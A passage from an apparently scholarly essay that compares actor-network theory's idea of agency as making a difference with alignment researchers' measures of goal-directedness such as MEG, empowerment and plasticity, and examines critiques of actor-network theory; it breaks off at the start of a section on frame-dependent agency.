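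A MEG score of 0 can mislead too. Suppose a trainer has taught a mouse to go left when a bell rings once and right when it rings twice, and both signals are equally common. The mouse scores 0 for any goal that concerns only where it ends up, but 0.69 if the goal can also depend on the bell. MacDermott and colleagues make this point about systems that take an instruction as part of their input, as chatbots do. A researcher who recorded a chatbot's effects but ignored its users' requests might conclude that an obedient system had no aim. MacDermott and colleagues therefore treat the score as a measure of the evidence that a particular set of variables provides. Rajcic and Søgaard go further and conclude that such scores measure only how well a formal model fits a system.

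### No goal without influence

Inferences in the other direction are safer. MacDermott and colleagues prove that a system's MEG for a utility function is 0 if no causal path leads from the system's decisions to anything the function depends on.

Suppose a football fan shouts at a recording of last night's match. The shouting doesn't change the team's chance of having won, so the fan scores 0 for the same reason as the mouse that ends up in the black hole whichever way it goes. The fan may care a great deal about the result, but nothing the fan does while watching counts as pursuing it.

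A system with a MEG above 0 for some outcome must therefore be able to affect that outcome. The proof also shows that a causal path is not enough for a positive score, because the score is still 0 if every policy leads to the same average utility. If the score is positive, at least two policies must lead to different averages, so in some circumstances a change in the system's choices would change the outcome. The system then passes the causal version of the actant test for that outcome.

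The test for adaptation also requires a decision to have effects, because it counts only adaptation for the sake of consequences. Orseau and colleagues' comparison of agents and devices has no such requirement. It works from a record of inputs and outputs, so a program that sends chess moves down a disconnected cable could still look like an agent if the analyst assumes an environment in which the moves would have effects.

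### Optimizers that affect nothing

A system needs influence in an environment to *pursue* a goal there, but the proof doesn't rule out that a system with no influence yet is disposed to pursue one. Suppose the disconnected chess program runs on a computer with no screen or network connection and works out strong moves that nobody sees. Its MEG for winning games is 0 because its moves can't affect any game. If someone connects it to an online chess site, it will start winning and its MEG will probably be high, even though its code hasn't changed, because MEG describes a system in a particular environment.

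Latour's ban on agencies that leave no trace excludes the program while it is disconnected. However, he also allows trials in laboratories and thought experiments. If connecting the program to a chessboard in a laboratory counts as a trial, the program passes, and so does every other optimizer. Almost nothing would fail such a trial, though. Even a rock in a crate would pass, because someone could take it out and throw it through a window.

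Whether the program makes a difference also depends on what it might affect. A running computer warms the room, so the program makes a difference to the temperature even if it makes none to chess. The builders in Flint's sealed chamber make a large difference to the bricks and none to anyone outside, so whether they count as actants depends on whether the account is about the chamber or the town around it.

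Missing the isolated optimizer is a problem for AI safety, because developers want to know what a model is disposed to do before they connect it to anything. They find out by running trials, which is a reason to count trials when deciding whether a model is an actant. But if trials count, every model that an evaluator reports on passes, because it has made a difference to what the evaluator did, whatever is in the report. The evaluator needs to know how the model behaved, and knowing that it is an actant does not help with that.

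### How much a pass is worth

A test result can be evidence for a hypothesis without proving it. A fever, for example, makes flu more likely because people without flu usually don't have one. The strength of the evidence depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often the result occurs when the hypothesis is true than when it is false.

Suppose, for illustration, that 30% of the deployed systems a researcher is looking at are optimizers, meaning that they steer toward goals. Suppose that all optimizers pass the actant test and that 98% of the other systems do. By Bayes' rule:

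P(optimizer | pass) = (0.30 × 1) ÷ (0.30 × 1 + 0.70 × 0.98) = 0.304

The likelihood ratio is 1 ÷ 0.98, or about 1.02, and the probability rises from 30% to 30.4%.

The 98% is invented, but a much lower figure would be hard to defend. People usually deploy things because they expect them to make a difference. Even a disconnected "close door" button in an elevator makes a difference by giving passengers something to press. Interventionism also counts omissions as causes. If a gardener doesn't water a plant and it dies, that omission caused its death, since watering it would have kept it alive. By the same reasoning, an alarm that stays silent during a fire makes a difference to everyone who sleeps through the fire.

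A failure would be far more informative. With these numbers, no optimizer fails, so a failure would reduce the probability that a system is an optimizer from 30% to zero. If one optimizer in a thousand failed because it was isolated, a failure would still reduce that probability to about 2%. But only about 1.4% of the systems would fail, so a researcher who tested a hundred could expect to rule out one or two and learn almost nothing about the rest.

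Repeating the test does not help much either, because the trials are not independent. Whatever lets a system affect people one day will usually let it do so the next. A speed bump can pass the test every day for years without adding to the evidence that it has a goal. Even if the trials were independent, fifty passes would raise the probability that a system has a goal only from 30% to about 54%.

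Another test is to change the consequences of a system's actions and see whether the system adapts. If 90% of optimizers and 10% of other systems passed, a pass would raise the probability that a system is an optimizer from 30% to 79%. These numbers are invented too, and real tests may do worse, but a test can come close to them only if most things without goals fail it.

Latour's stronger test counts something as an actor only if nothing else could replace it. More things fail this test, but they are often the wrong things. Developers can run many identical copies of an AI model, and if one copy stops, another can take over with the same result. A single copy may therefore fail the test however determinedly it pursues a goal, while an unusual rock that diverts a stream might pass. Passing the stronger test could even be evidence against having a goal.

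### Degrees of influence

Perhaps a yes or no is too crude, and a system that makes a very large difference is more likely to have a goal. Researchers already have a measure of how much difference a system can make, called *empowerment*. Alexander Klyubin and colleagues introduced it in 2005 as a measure of how far a system can influence what it will observe:

empowerment = max over ways of choosing actions of I(actions; resulting observation)

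I is mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing the actions reduces uncertainty about the observation. A working light switch gives its user 1 bit, because its two positions lead to two distinguishable results. A dial with eight distinguishable brightness levels gives 3 bits. If someone cuts the wire, both give 0. *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity* (2026) explains that Klyubin's version assumes a system carries out a whole run of actions without reacting along the way, and that Philippe Capdepuy extended it in 2011 to systems that respond to feedback.

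Some recent work treats empowerment as a sign of agency. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) defines agency almost as the causal version of the actant test does, by requiring that interventions on a system's actions change the probabilities of future states outside it. The paper uses empowerment as a proxy for this, but warns that the measure can come out too high if an analyst mistakes outside events for the system's choices. Crediting a crossing guard with the changes of a traffic light that runs on a timer would be such a mistake. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, simulated a T-shaped maze and used empowerment to sort systems into zero, intermediate and high agency. They calculated it from the observations a system *anticipates*, so a system's place on their scale depends on its model of the maze.

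Empowerment is a poor guide to a system's goal because the usual definition leaves out what the system actually does. It considers every way of choosing actions and takes the one with the most influence. Capdepuy writes, "The actual controller of the agent is not considered." On the grid without ice, the cheese-seeking mouse, the coin-tossing mouse and the mouse that always goes left all have an empowerment of 1 bit, because any of them *could* go either way. Similarly, a car with a full tank has more empowerment than one with an empty tank, regardless of who is driving or where they want to go.

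Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, also define empowerment for a single agent with a fixed policy. That brings the controller back in, but the results are strange. Suppose a mouse sees where the cheese is, moves, and then sees which side it is on. Their formula counts only the information that the move adds to what one could have predicted from earlier observations. For three of the mice, this gives:

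- The mouse that tosses a coin has 1 bit of empowerment and a MEG for the cheese of 0.
- The mouse that heads for the cheese 80% of the time has 0.72 bits and a MEG of 0.19.
- The mouse that always heads for the cheese has 0 bits and a MEG of 0.69.

The more reliably the mouse pursues the cheese, the less influence it has under the formula. Anyone who knows where the cheese is can predict where the most reliable mouse will end up, so its move adds no information. A large influence by this measure would be a reason to suspect that the mouse was moving at random.

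Abel and colleagues pair empowerment with *plasticity*, which measures how much a system's observations influence its actions. They define it as the directed information from observations to actions, maximized over a chosen set of environments. A system that always does the same thing or follows a fixed schedule has a plasticity of 0. Plasticity improves on the actant test because it excludes the mouse that ignores the cheese, whether the mouse goes left or tosses a coin (as long as the coin is not one of its observations).

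A system can't have the maximum of both learning and control. Abel and colleagues prove that the two quantities, measured over the same period, can't add up to more than a fixed limit. They imagine a mouse in a row of rooms, each with a light and a lever. At one end of the row, the lever does nothing and the light changes at random, so the mouse learns the most and controls nothing. At the other end, the lever controls the light completely, so the mouse learns nothing new by looking at it. In the rooms between, the mouse learns something from the light and has some control over it.

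They also speculate that a system is an agent if and only if its empowerment and plasticity are both above 0. But neither depends on the system's goal. A mouse that always runs toward the cheese has the same empowerment and plasticity as one that always runs away from it. A toy that repeats what children say, with a few words changed at random, has some of both, because the children affect what it says and it affects what they say next. On the single-agent version of empowerment, the toy would be an agent and the mouse that never misses the cheese would not. The usual version would count the mouse as an agent, but only by again ignoring its policy.

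If we measure plasticity and empowerment for one particular system and its environment, the suggestion also has the odd consequence that whenever the system qualifies as an agent, so does the environment. Any toy that qualified would make the playroom an agent too. In their framework, an agent is a rule that turns observations into actions, and an environment is a rule that turns actions into observations, so exchanging the labels turns each into the other. They prove that an agent's plasticity equals its environment's empowerment, and that its empowerment equals its environment's plasticity. A system that has some of each therefore has an environment that does too. In their example of a poker game between Alice and Bob, Alice's influence on Bob is the same quantity as Bob's responsiveness to Alice, which seems right for two players. An actor-network theorist might welcome the symmetry even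 for toys and playrooms, since it avoids deciding in advance which side acts. It doesn't help a safety researcher who wants to know which of the two has a goal.

A system with a harmful goal can do more damage if it has more influence, so a safety researcher would want to know about both. It makes sense to measure them separately, as *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* does by comparing a model's performance with what its own abilities would allow. A score above 1 means the researchers have underestimated the model's abilities.

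### Cases compared

The table applies both kinds of test to these cases and to some from earlier sections. Nothing in the table scores above 0 on MEG for an outcome it cannot affect.

| Case | Does it make a difference? | Does it pursue a goal? |
|---|---|---|
| Barometer | Not to the storm, but it does to a sailor who reads it | No; the needle would follow the air pressure whatever its readings led to |
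| Rock that happens to fit a pipe | Yes, to the flow of water | No, because it would not adapt to a wider pipe (Kenton and colleagues) |
| Thermostat | Yes, to the temperature | Not on its own, but it does together with the process that created it (Kenton and colleagues) |
| Mouse that tosses a coin | Yes, to whether it gets the cheese, if the cheese's position is fixed | MEG of 0 for every utility function |
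| Mouse that always goes left | Yes, to whether it gets the cheese, if the cheese's position is fixed | MEG of 0 for the cheese and 0.69 for being on the left |
| Mouse that always heads for the cheese | Yes, to whether it gets the cheese | MEG of 0.69 for the cheese |
| AlphaGo's frozen policy network during a game | Yes, to the opponent's replies | Yes, if a goal only has to explain its moves well; no, if it has to adapt to new rules |
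| Builders in a sealed chamber | Yes, to the bricks, but not to anyone outside | Yes; the chamber as a whole is an optimizing system in Flint's sense |
| Fan shouting at a recorded match | Not to the result | MEG of 0 for the result, however much the fan cares about it |
| Chess program on a disconnected computer | Not to any game until someone connects it | MEG of 0 for winning while disconnected, and probably a high score once connected |

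## Whether the disagreement is only about a word

Passing the actant test is very weak evidence that something has a goal, so sociologists and alignment researchers may be using one word for two properties. That would explain why they judge sentences like "ChatGPT is an agent" differently. But this difference in meaning does not account for everything that actor-network theorists claim about people and things, and several critics in the social sciences argue that ANT's use of the word does real harm.

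### Banning the word

The philosopher William James described a man who walks around a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving so that the trunk stays between them. The man goes around the squirrel if "going around" means being north of it, then east, south and west, but not if it means being in front of it, then beside it, then behind it. James thought that once people distinguish the two meanings, they have nothing left to argue about.

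David Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes* (2011), calls a dispute verbal when it arises wholly because the parties disagree about what a word means. Since people often cannot define their own words, he offers a test that does not depend on definitions:

1. Ban the disputed word, along with its undisputed synonyms.
2. Look for a sentence in the remaining vocabulary that the parties still disagree about, and whose truth or falsity would settle the original dispute.
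3. If there is such a sentence, the dispute was at least partly about something other than the word. If there is none, it was probably verbal.

Banning a disputed word can show whether a disagreement is only about that word. Without the word "murderer", people who argue over whether a defendant is one will usually still disagree about what the defendant did with a knife, whereas people who argue over whether Pluto is a planet will have trouble finding anything else about Pluto to disagree on.

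Suppose a sociologist says that a chatbot is an agent and an engineer says that it is not. If neither can use the words "agent", "actor" or "agency", the sociologist has to say that the chatbot makes a difference to what people do, and the engineer has to say that it does not steer toward a goal. The engineer has no reason to deny the first claim, and the sociologist may have no opinion on the second.

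The sociologist and the engineer might also disagree about whether the chatbot steers toward a goal, but that would not explain their dispute over the word. If they agreed that it does, both would call it an agent, but if they agreed that it does not, the sociologist would still call it an agent and the engineer would still refuse. Chalmers requires agreement on the new sentence to settle the dispute over the old one whichever answer they agree on, and here it does so only if they agree that the chatbot steers toward a goal.

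Chalmers stresses that whether a dispute over a sentence is verbal depends on who is arguing. Two alignment researchers who disagree about whether a chatbot is an agent may well make different predictions about what it will do when someone blocks its route to a result. If so, they would still disagree if they stopped using the word "agent".

The method can also be repeated on the replacement words, such as "goal". AlphaGo's frozen policy network counts as an agent under Orseau and colleagues' test but not under Kenton and colleagues'. Yet both teams could agree about every move the network would make, even if the rules of the game changed. If "goal" is banned as well as "agent", it is hard to find a fact about the network on which the teams would disagree, which suggests that alignment researchers can have verbal disputes among themselves too.

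Both the sociologist and the engineer can accept all of the following:

- ChatGPT changes how some students work together.
- A speed bump slows drivers, and it does not replace itself when a road crew digs it up.
- People move intentionally and billiard balls do not.
- A mouse that tosses a coin can make a difference to whether it gets the cheese without pursuing the cheese.

Other sentences stay in dispute without the banned words:

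- A sociologist should explain how scientists reached agreement partly by what the things they studied did.
- An account of an event should describe people and things in the same terms.
- A thing keeps some of its capacities when its surroundings change.

The first two mainly divide sociologists, while the third matters to anyone who wants to predict what an AI system will do in a new setting.

### When the word still matters

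Someone might object that even after we list everything a chatbot changes and everything it would do if obstructed, we can still ask whether it *really* acts. Chalmers allows that this can happen with basic concepts. If a language's only moral word were "good", people who banned it could no longer state their moral disagreements, but they would still have them. If agency were as basic as goodness, banning the word "agency" might also hide a real dispute.

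Chalmers usually responds to leftover questions by asking what depends on the answer. A safety researcher who already knew how a system would respond to every obstacle would gain little from learning that it really acts. If asking whether it really acts is a way of asking about responsibility or experience, it is clearer to ask about those directly.

Cohnitz (2020), in *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements*, notes that the right response to a merely verbal dispute seems to be to declare it over. But Chalmers points out that the use of some words has consequences. Much depends on whether a community counts an act as "torture" or "terrorism", even when people agree on what happened. "Agent" is a milder word, but a manager who tells staff that an agent chose whom to dismiss encourages them to blame something other than the manager. A sociologist and an engineer can therefore agree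 on every fact about a chatbot and still have a reason to argue about whether to call it an agent.

### Who knows what the scallops did?

*Epistemological Chicken* (1992), by Harry Collins and Steven Yearley, was an early attack on ANT from other sociologists of science. The title refers to the game in which players stand in the path of a car and the last to jump aside wins. Collins and Yearley thought sociologists of science had been playing a similar game, with each new school doubting more than the one before. They thought ANT had gone furthest, by refusing to give even human beings a special place.

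Collins and Yearley object that sociologists lack the expertise to establish what scallops do. Sociologists know how to study people, so they can explain how a group of scientists came to agree without first assuming that the scientists were right. But if Callon's account of the Brittany project gives the scallop larvae a part in the outcome, someone has to establish what the larvae did, and the people equipped to do that are marine biologists, whose claims the sociologist was supposed to be examining. Treating the larvae as actors therefore returns authority to the scientists, and the result is an old-fashioned history, told in a radical new vocabulary, in which nature settles the question. A similar problem arises for Latour's essay on door closers, where engineers are the experts.

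In *Don't Throw the Baby Out with the Bath School!*, Callon and Latour (1992) summarize the charge against them as bringing back naturalism and technical determinism. They answer that their program is the only way out of a quandary that Collins and Yearley created for themselves. If only people can count as explanations, then scallops and door closers are powerless, although they plainly affect what happens. If things explain events by themselves, the result is technical determinism, which both sides reject. Callon and Latour say the choice is either to alternate "between two absurdities" or to redistribute the roles.

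This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that only social causes count. Collins does seem to privilege the social, and *Scientific Rationality and the "Even Stronger Program"* suggests calling him a "sociological foundationalist" instead of his own label, "empirical relativist". But the reply does not show where a sociologist's evidence about larvae should come from. Callon has to trust the biologists, learn some biology or leave the matter open.

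Collins and Yearley would still disagree with Callon and Latour if neither side could use the word "actor", so their dispute is not just about the word. They disagree about how to study science, and that has little bearing on which things have goals. An engineer evaluating an AI system has no comparable reason to avoid relying on what other engineers know about it.

### Consequences without agency

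In *Artifacts have consequences, not agency*, the anthropologist Alf Hornborg (2017) accepts that artifacts affect what happens but objects to calling this agency. Latour defines an actor by the difference it makes, so he and Hornborg could agree about every effect of an artifact and disagree only about the word.

Hornborg has a political reason for caring about the name. He argues that researchers can expose exploitative and unsustainable global power relations only if they keep distinctions including those between sentient and non-sentient things and between the symbolic and the non-symbolic. He draws on the Marxist idea of *fetishism*, the mistake of treating a power that comes from relations among people as if it belonged to a thing. A banknote, for example, seems to have the power to buy bread, but only because people accept it. Someone who writes that the banknote acts may describe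 its effects correctly and still hide the people and institutions that make them possible.

Latour replies to such critics that he does not deny the difference between people and things. In *Reassembling the Social*, he insists that ANT "is not, I repeat is not" the establishment of an absurd symmetry between humans and nonhumans. Being symmetrical, he says, means not imposing an asymmetry in advance between intentional human action and a material world of causes. He adds in a note that he had largely given up the language of symmetry because readers took it to mean studying nature and society side by side, when he wanted to do without both categories.

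He defends this with the example of people building a brick wall. Within minutes, the work can involve a shouted order, the reaction of cement with water, the pull of a rope over a pulley and a match struck for a coworker's cigarette. Someone who first sorts these into social and material events will have trouble explaining how the wall went up. He also imagines trying to understand a battle by putting the soldiers, naked, on one side and a heap of tanks, rifles, paperwork and uniforms on the other, then asking how the two are related.

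Another note cites psychologists who found that two-month-old infants can tell intentional from unintentional movements. Latour accepts the finding and comments that "a difference is not a divide". He says toddlers know that people differ from billiard balls and can still follow both in one story.

These remarks answer the charge that ANT treats people and things as identical. They are less effective against Hornborg, who could accept all of them and still ask where an ANT account records the difference between the two. If a two-month-old can detect that difference, a researcher who has studied a factory or a bank should be able to say where it mattered. Latour could reply that words like "fetish" also discourage inquiry, since a critic who has dismissed an object's power as an illusion has little reason to find out what the object did. He complains that critical sociologists emptied this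 area of study by using the words "objectification" and "reification", and that ANT has to fill it again. Both dangers are real, so a study of money should ask what coins, ledgers and payment systems make possible, and who gains from people's belief that money works by itself.

Hornborg's distinctions would not give alignment researchers the concept they need either. If agency requires sentience, a non-sentient AI system is in the same category as asbestos and banknotes, even if it keeps finding new ways to reach a goal.

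### A general vocabulary and its price

The philosopher Philip Brey is more sympathetic to ANT. His *Artifacts as Social Agents* (2005) compares it with two rivals. Realists explain the effects of an artifact mainly by its physical design, so they would say that the contraceptive pill brought sexual freedom to a generation. Social constructivists explain those effects by how people interpret the artifact, and would say that people who were already changing their lives gave the pill its role.

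ANT removes the need to choose, which Brey counts as an advantage. It also allows generalizations that the other approaches do not. For example, if hotel guests keep leaving the front door open, the manager can hire a porter to close it or install a mechanical closer. In ANT's terms, both are *delegation*, the transfer of a task from some participants to others that do it more reliably.

But Brey argues that ANT achieves this generality "at the price of detail". A locked door keeps out people without a key, whatever they think of it. Pink clothes for baby girls promote a stereotype only because people associate pink with femininity. ANT can describe both as things that influence behavior, but people resist them in different ways. Someone who is locked out can force the lock, while someone who objects to the stereotype has to change what the color stands for or give people other symbols. An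 analyst who uses one word for both kinds of influence will find it hard to explain this difference.

Brey makes a similar point about people. A guest who ignores a notice may have misread it, want fresh air or dislike the manager, and the manager needs to know which. The shared vocabulary hides these differences. Anyone who uses it also can't call people oppressed or morally responsible without applying the same words to hotel keys.

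ANT's defenders can reply that a thin term is useful because it leaves these matters open. Sayes gives this methodological defense, and it suits Brey's examples fairly well. A researcher who starts from the fact that guests behave differently when a notice is present can then ask whether they understood it, resented it or never saw it. Latour did this with the two drivers near the school. He also warns researchers that people, unlike objects, produce a stream of information that is hard to stop once they start talking.

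Brey notices that Latour keeps using asymmetrical words, attributing intentions and desires to people, and that his analyses are usually better for it. He therefore proposes using both the common vocabulary, to find broad patterns, and a finer one, to explain how each influence works. This seems right, because ANT loses very little by starting with the common vocabulary but would lose a great deal by not letting researchers go beyond it.

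### Earthworms and new settings

Elder-Vass objects to specific words that Callon and Latour use. Callon writes of researchers negotiating with scallops, and Latour, in a book on an experimental transport system, writes of motors and doors that allow or forbid alliances. Elder-Vass replies that scallops cannot negotiate and that train doors do not forbid anything. Larvae that fail to do what the scientists want may look from the outside like a person refusing an offer, but only the person can understand the offer.

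Chalmers's test answers part of this objection. If we ban "negotiate", Callon and Elder-Vass can agree about which larvae attached themselves to the scientists' equipment, and neither thinks that the larvae considered any terms. The test does not answer Elder-Vass's complaint that ANT neglects people's abilities to interpret, evaluate, reflect and decide, which make negotiation possible. Latour prefers to look at the outside things that equip a person to act, but Elder-Vass replies that explaining these abilities does not show that people lack them. Recognizing them also does not commit anyone to a special metaphysical realm for human beings, just as recognizing that yeasts differ from everything else does not commit anyone to a special realm for yeasts.

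Elder-Vass's most important argument is that ANT officially treats every combination of people and things as unique, yet its researchers rely on inferences about *causal types*, classes of things with similar causal capacities. One of Latour's own studies follows scientists who concluded that earthworms were helping a tropical forest to spread by eating fertile soil inside the forest and excreting it on the sandy ground beyond. The scientists could observe only some of the worms, so to explain the movement of the forest's edge, they had to assume that the others would behave in much the same way. We make a similar inference in everyday life when we recognize a friend's raised hand as a greeting because we know what people with a similar upbringing mean by it. Elder-Vass argues that both inferences would be impossible if every combination were unique.

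McGrail (2008), in *Working with Substance*, traces the problem to the idea that entities, in John Law's well-known formulation, "have no inherent qualities" and acquire their attributes from their relations with other entities. If that is true, a thing moved to a new setting has new relations and may no longer be the same thing. ANT can still account for regularities, but only as something people work to produce. In Latour's account, Pasteur's anthrax vaccine worked on farms because Pasteur had extended the conditions of his laboratory to them.

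McGrail contrasts this with what he saw among industrial design students. One of them, Nicolas, was building a chair from a new recycled material that bends where it is flat and stiffens where it curves. He studied samples and planned the chair around these properties, with a sharp dip between the seat and the back. He also tried out shapes in polystyrene, but he knew they were only a rough guide because his own material would behave differently. He expected that material to behave in the chair partly as it had in the samples.

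The dispute over causal types does not depend on the word "agent", and it matters a great deal for AI. A developer may test one copy of a model and then run thousands of untested copies. The test result is evidence about those copies only if they share capacities with the tested one. Latour's story about the vaccine is a useful warning about how far such results carry over, because a model may behave well under test conditions that its users never reproduce. But if nothing carried over unless someone rebuilt the original setting, there would be little point in testing a model before releasing it.

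An actor-network theorist can use the actant test without holding the extreme view. She can ask what difference a door closer made at one hotel and still believe that closers of the same model have similar springs. The conflict with alignment research comes from a theory about properties that often accompanies the test.

### Two jobs for a concept

Chalmers recommends asking what job we want a concept to do and then which concept can do it, instead of asking what something "really" is. He expects most contested philosophical terms to have several useful concepts related to them. In *Moby-Dick*, for example, the narrator Ishmael insists that a whale is a fish while granting that it has lungs and warm blood. He and the biologist Linnaeus need not disagree about any facts. Ishmael's grouping is sensible for a crew deciding what to hunt at sea, but it would mislead someone who wants to know whether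 a whale will drown if a net holds it under water, because most of the animals in the group breathe through gills.

Suppose the hotel has a porter, a mechanical closer and a notice asking guests to shut the door, and someone wants to know why the lobby stayed warm all winter. The actant test suits this question because it counts each of the three if the door would have stood open more often without it. A list restricted to things that steer toward goals would include the porter but omit the closer, which may have shut the door most often.

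Suppose a guest wedges the door open with a newspaper. The closer keeps pulling and the notice stays on the wall, but the porter removes the newspaper. An observer could have predicted this from knowing that only the porter was steering toward a shut door, but not from knowing that all three had helped to keep it shut.

ANT does have a term that resembles a goal. Brey explains a *program of action* as an aim that the analyst assigns to participants as the starting point for a description. An analyst can assign the program "keep the door shut" to both the closer and the porter, and then describe how guests and newspapers interfere with it. This helps organize the story, but the analyst can assign the program without checking whether the closer would look for another way to shut the door.

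Mistakes also have different consequences in the two jobs. Latour quotes the sociologist Diane Vaughan's history of the launch of the space shuttle *Challenger*, in which a team inspected the launch pad for ice and managers postponed the launch so the team could inspect it again. An account of that morning would make no sense without the ice, but including an irrelevant bolt would only make it a little too long. A broad concept is therefore useful for making a list, but it is a defect when predicting how something will respond to an obstacle, because it puts the porter in the same class as the notice.

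The actant concept can help with prediction. If the closer made a difference all winter, the manager can expect a colder lobby after removing it, as long as nobody takes over its task. The prediction fails if the porter responds by standing at the door all day, which the manager can foresee only by knowing what the porter is trying to achieve. Besides the porter's aim, whether the door will be shut depends on the strength of the spring, the number of guests and whether the porter can reach the newspaper. Similarly, an evaluator who finds that an AI system steers toward a goal needs to know which tools and people it could work through, and the actant test is a reasonable way to start listing them.

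The two definitions are compatible, since a person can use one to list the participants in an event and the other to predict what some of them will do next. They conflict only when someone adds another claim, such as that making a difference is all there is to agency, or that things without goals never affect events in ways worth studying. A more radical claim is that agency is never a property of a single thing. If that were true, it would be a mistake to say that the porter steers and the closer does not, however well that description predicted what happened to the newspaper.

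## Whether agency belongs to a system, a network or an observer

Three claims about the hotel porter are easy to confuse. The first is that many things help keep the lobby door shut, including the spring, the hinges and the manager who pays the porter's wages. The second is that the ability to keep it shut belongs to all of these together, not to the porter. The third is that the porter is an agent only because other people treat the porter as one, by giving instructions, asking for reasons and complaining about drafts.

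The porter can steer toward a shut door even if other things help to shut it. The actant test supports only the claim that these other things contribute. The claims that agency is an effect of a network, or that it depends on what observers attribute, are stronger. If either is true, the porter alone may not be an agent.

### The director and the fax machine

Callon and Law (1997), in *After the individual in society*, defend the claim that agency belongs to a network with the example of Andrew, the energetic director of a large British laboratory. He gathers information from his staff, negotiates with colleagues, visits head office, meets contacts in London and flies to European Community offices in Brussels. They imagine taking away his telephones, fax machine, secretary, computer and flights, and having his staff ignore him or treat him as a porter. They suggest that he would then no longer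 be a strategist.

They then give him his equipment back and describe a meeting. Tables on his desk show how much working time each project is getting, and the most important one is getting too little. Andrew can step in before it falls behind schedule, but only because scientists fill in time slips and administrators check and code them. Callon and Law conclude that "strategic action is a collective property". Calling Andrew a strategist is misleading shorthand for what Andrew, the fax machine, the time slips and the staff can do together.

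Law explained in his 1992 notes why people use such shorthand. When a network acts as a single block, people see only the action and its apparently simple author, not the network. A television is one object to its owner while it works, but becomes a network of components and repairs when it breaks down. Law calls this simplification *punctualization* and stresses that it can always fail. In the 1997 paper, he and Callon add that every stable arrangement is both a point and a network, and that speaking of it as an individual is sometimes useful.

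The thought experiment shows that Andrew needs a network, but not that the network has the ability and he lacks it. Finding out what Andrew contributes would require putting a different director at his desk and keeping everything else the same. If the new director saw the same tables and let the project slip, some of the strategy came from Andrew. Callon and Law do not consider this comparison, and their answer to the one they do consider is also a guess, because a director who lost his telephone might buy another.

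They are right that Andrew's power depends on how others treat him, because he cannot direct a laboratory if nobody follows his instructions. But tests for goals account for this dependence. The chess program on a disconnected computer scores 0 on MEG, the goal-directedness measure of MacDermott and colleagues, but would probably score highly if someone connected the computer.

Flint would accept much of the network claim. He too attributes optimization to a whole arrangement and doubts that there is always a fact about which part does it. Callon and Law compare strategic action to a "cybernetic loop" that tries to regulate itself and partly draws its own boundary between inside and outside. This is close to a description of an optimizing system, but they treat it as one arrangement among many. Another is a nuclear power plant, which they hope behaves like a predictable automaton. A third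 is high-energy physics, where, according to research by Karin Knorr-Cetina that they cite, nobody can separate the scientists' contributions from those of the particle detectors, and the person who presents the results may have had no part in the experiment.

The network claim is less helpful when someone has to decide what to test. If Andrew's strategy belongs to the laboratory because he could not plan without it, by the same reasoning it also belongs to the ministry that funds the laboratory and the taxpayers who fund the ministry. Callon and Law can accept this because they think action has no identifiable source. But an evaluator with limited time to examine an AI system has to draw a boundary somewhere.

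### Agency as a social license

In *Agents without Agency*, Timaite and Castelle (2025) look for agency in the judgments people make about one another and about machines. To find out what AI researchers mean by the word, they searched Google Scholar for phrases such as "AI agent" and "language agent", read the most-cited results, and followed citations backward and forward. They chose a few exemplary definitions, including six from 1993 to 1997, and discussed more recent papers on language models.

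They compared the six older definitions using N. J. Enfield and Paul Kockelman's scheme from linguistic anthropology, which divides agency into flexibility and accountability. Flexibility means controlling one's behavior, designing it to accomplish something and anticipating how others will react. Accountability means that others can praise or blame the agent, and that the agent can have rights and duties to act. All six definitions included control and design. Only the definition by Cristiano Castelfranchi, a researcher on multi-agent systems, included anticipation or any form of accountability. For him, an agent that benefits from another's action may be expected to return the favor.

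This shows that most of these researchers left out accountability, but not that they were wrong to do so. Engineers can define a bridge without saying who is liable if it collapses. Timaite and Castelle therefore also need a reason why accountability is part of agency.

Timaite and Castelle draw this reason from studies of how people recognize agents. In Samoan, for example, speakers can mark "the boy" differently in "the boy threw the rock" than in "the boy fell", which gives anthropologists evidence of whom the speakers see as an agent. Timaite and Castelle also cite an experiment by Fabian Anicker and a colleague in which some people who had used ChatGPT credited it with an agent-like quality and others did not. They conclude that agency is a status that arises in social interaction and can vary with the observer. They endorse the anthropologist Laura Ahearn's remark that agency "is not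 a quantity that can be measured", and call it nonsensical to say that an AI system's agency is increasing.

Their alternative builds on *The Matrix of AI Agency* (2024), by the sociologists Anicker, Flaßhoff and Marcinkowski. As Timaite and Castelle report it, this theory replaces the question of what agency really is with questions about how people tell agents from non-agents and when they start treating AI systems as agents. People *license* something as an agent when they treat it as able to answer for its actions. Only some people can grant this license, and they don't grant it to everything. Timaite and Castelle give the example of self-driving cars in California, where the state has granted and revoked a limited license of this kind.

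They prefer this theory to actor-network theory (ANT) because, they say, ANT largely leaves the categories "human" and "nonhuman" unexamined and fails to deal with power and accountability. They cite the sociologist Monica Casper, who warned in 1994 that attributing agency to nonhumans could deflect attention from what people are accountable for.

The complaint about categories is too strong. Callon and Law ask when an embryo becomes a human being, when doctors may turn off a life-support system, and why people accuse dogs but not cars of "attacking" children, and they cite the same article by Casper. The complaint about accountability is fairer. Even Sayes, who defends ANT as a method, had raised a similar one.

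However, an alignment researcher wants to know how a system behaves, and a license does not determine that. If the state revokes a car's permit, its software stays the same, and on a private track the car would still steer around a fallen branch. People can also grant licenses for reasons that have little to do with steering. Callon and Law mention the animal trials of the eighteenth century, whose verdicts probably did not change how the animals behaved afterward.

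Observers can disagree about agency even when there is something to measure, just as two doctors can disagree about whether a shadow on an X-ray is a tumor. Timaite and Castelle argue more convincingly that nobody can be accountable alone, so if being an agent means being accountable to others, agency cannot be a property of one system. But alignment researchers do not use the word "agent" that way, so much of this dispute is verbal in Chalmers's sense.

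Only the disagreement about measurement is more than verbal, and their own scheme weakens their position on it. Enfield describes flexibility as a capacity, which may belong to an individual or to a group of people and machines. Suppose a program that negotiates prices predicts sellers' responses correctly about half the time, and its next version does so nine times in ten. The program's ability to anticipate others has increased, whatever anyone thinks of its status as an agent.

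### Four choices behind a verdict

Some AI researchers have reached a related conclusion without starting from accountability. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel and colleagues define agency as a capacity to steer outcomes toward a goal, much as alignment researchers do. They take four conditions for it largely from work by Barandiaran, who later co-wrote the paper that called ChatGPT a "library-that-talks". They argue that an observer has to make a choice before applying each condition:

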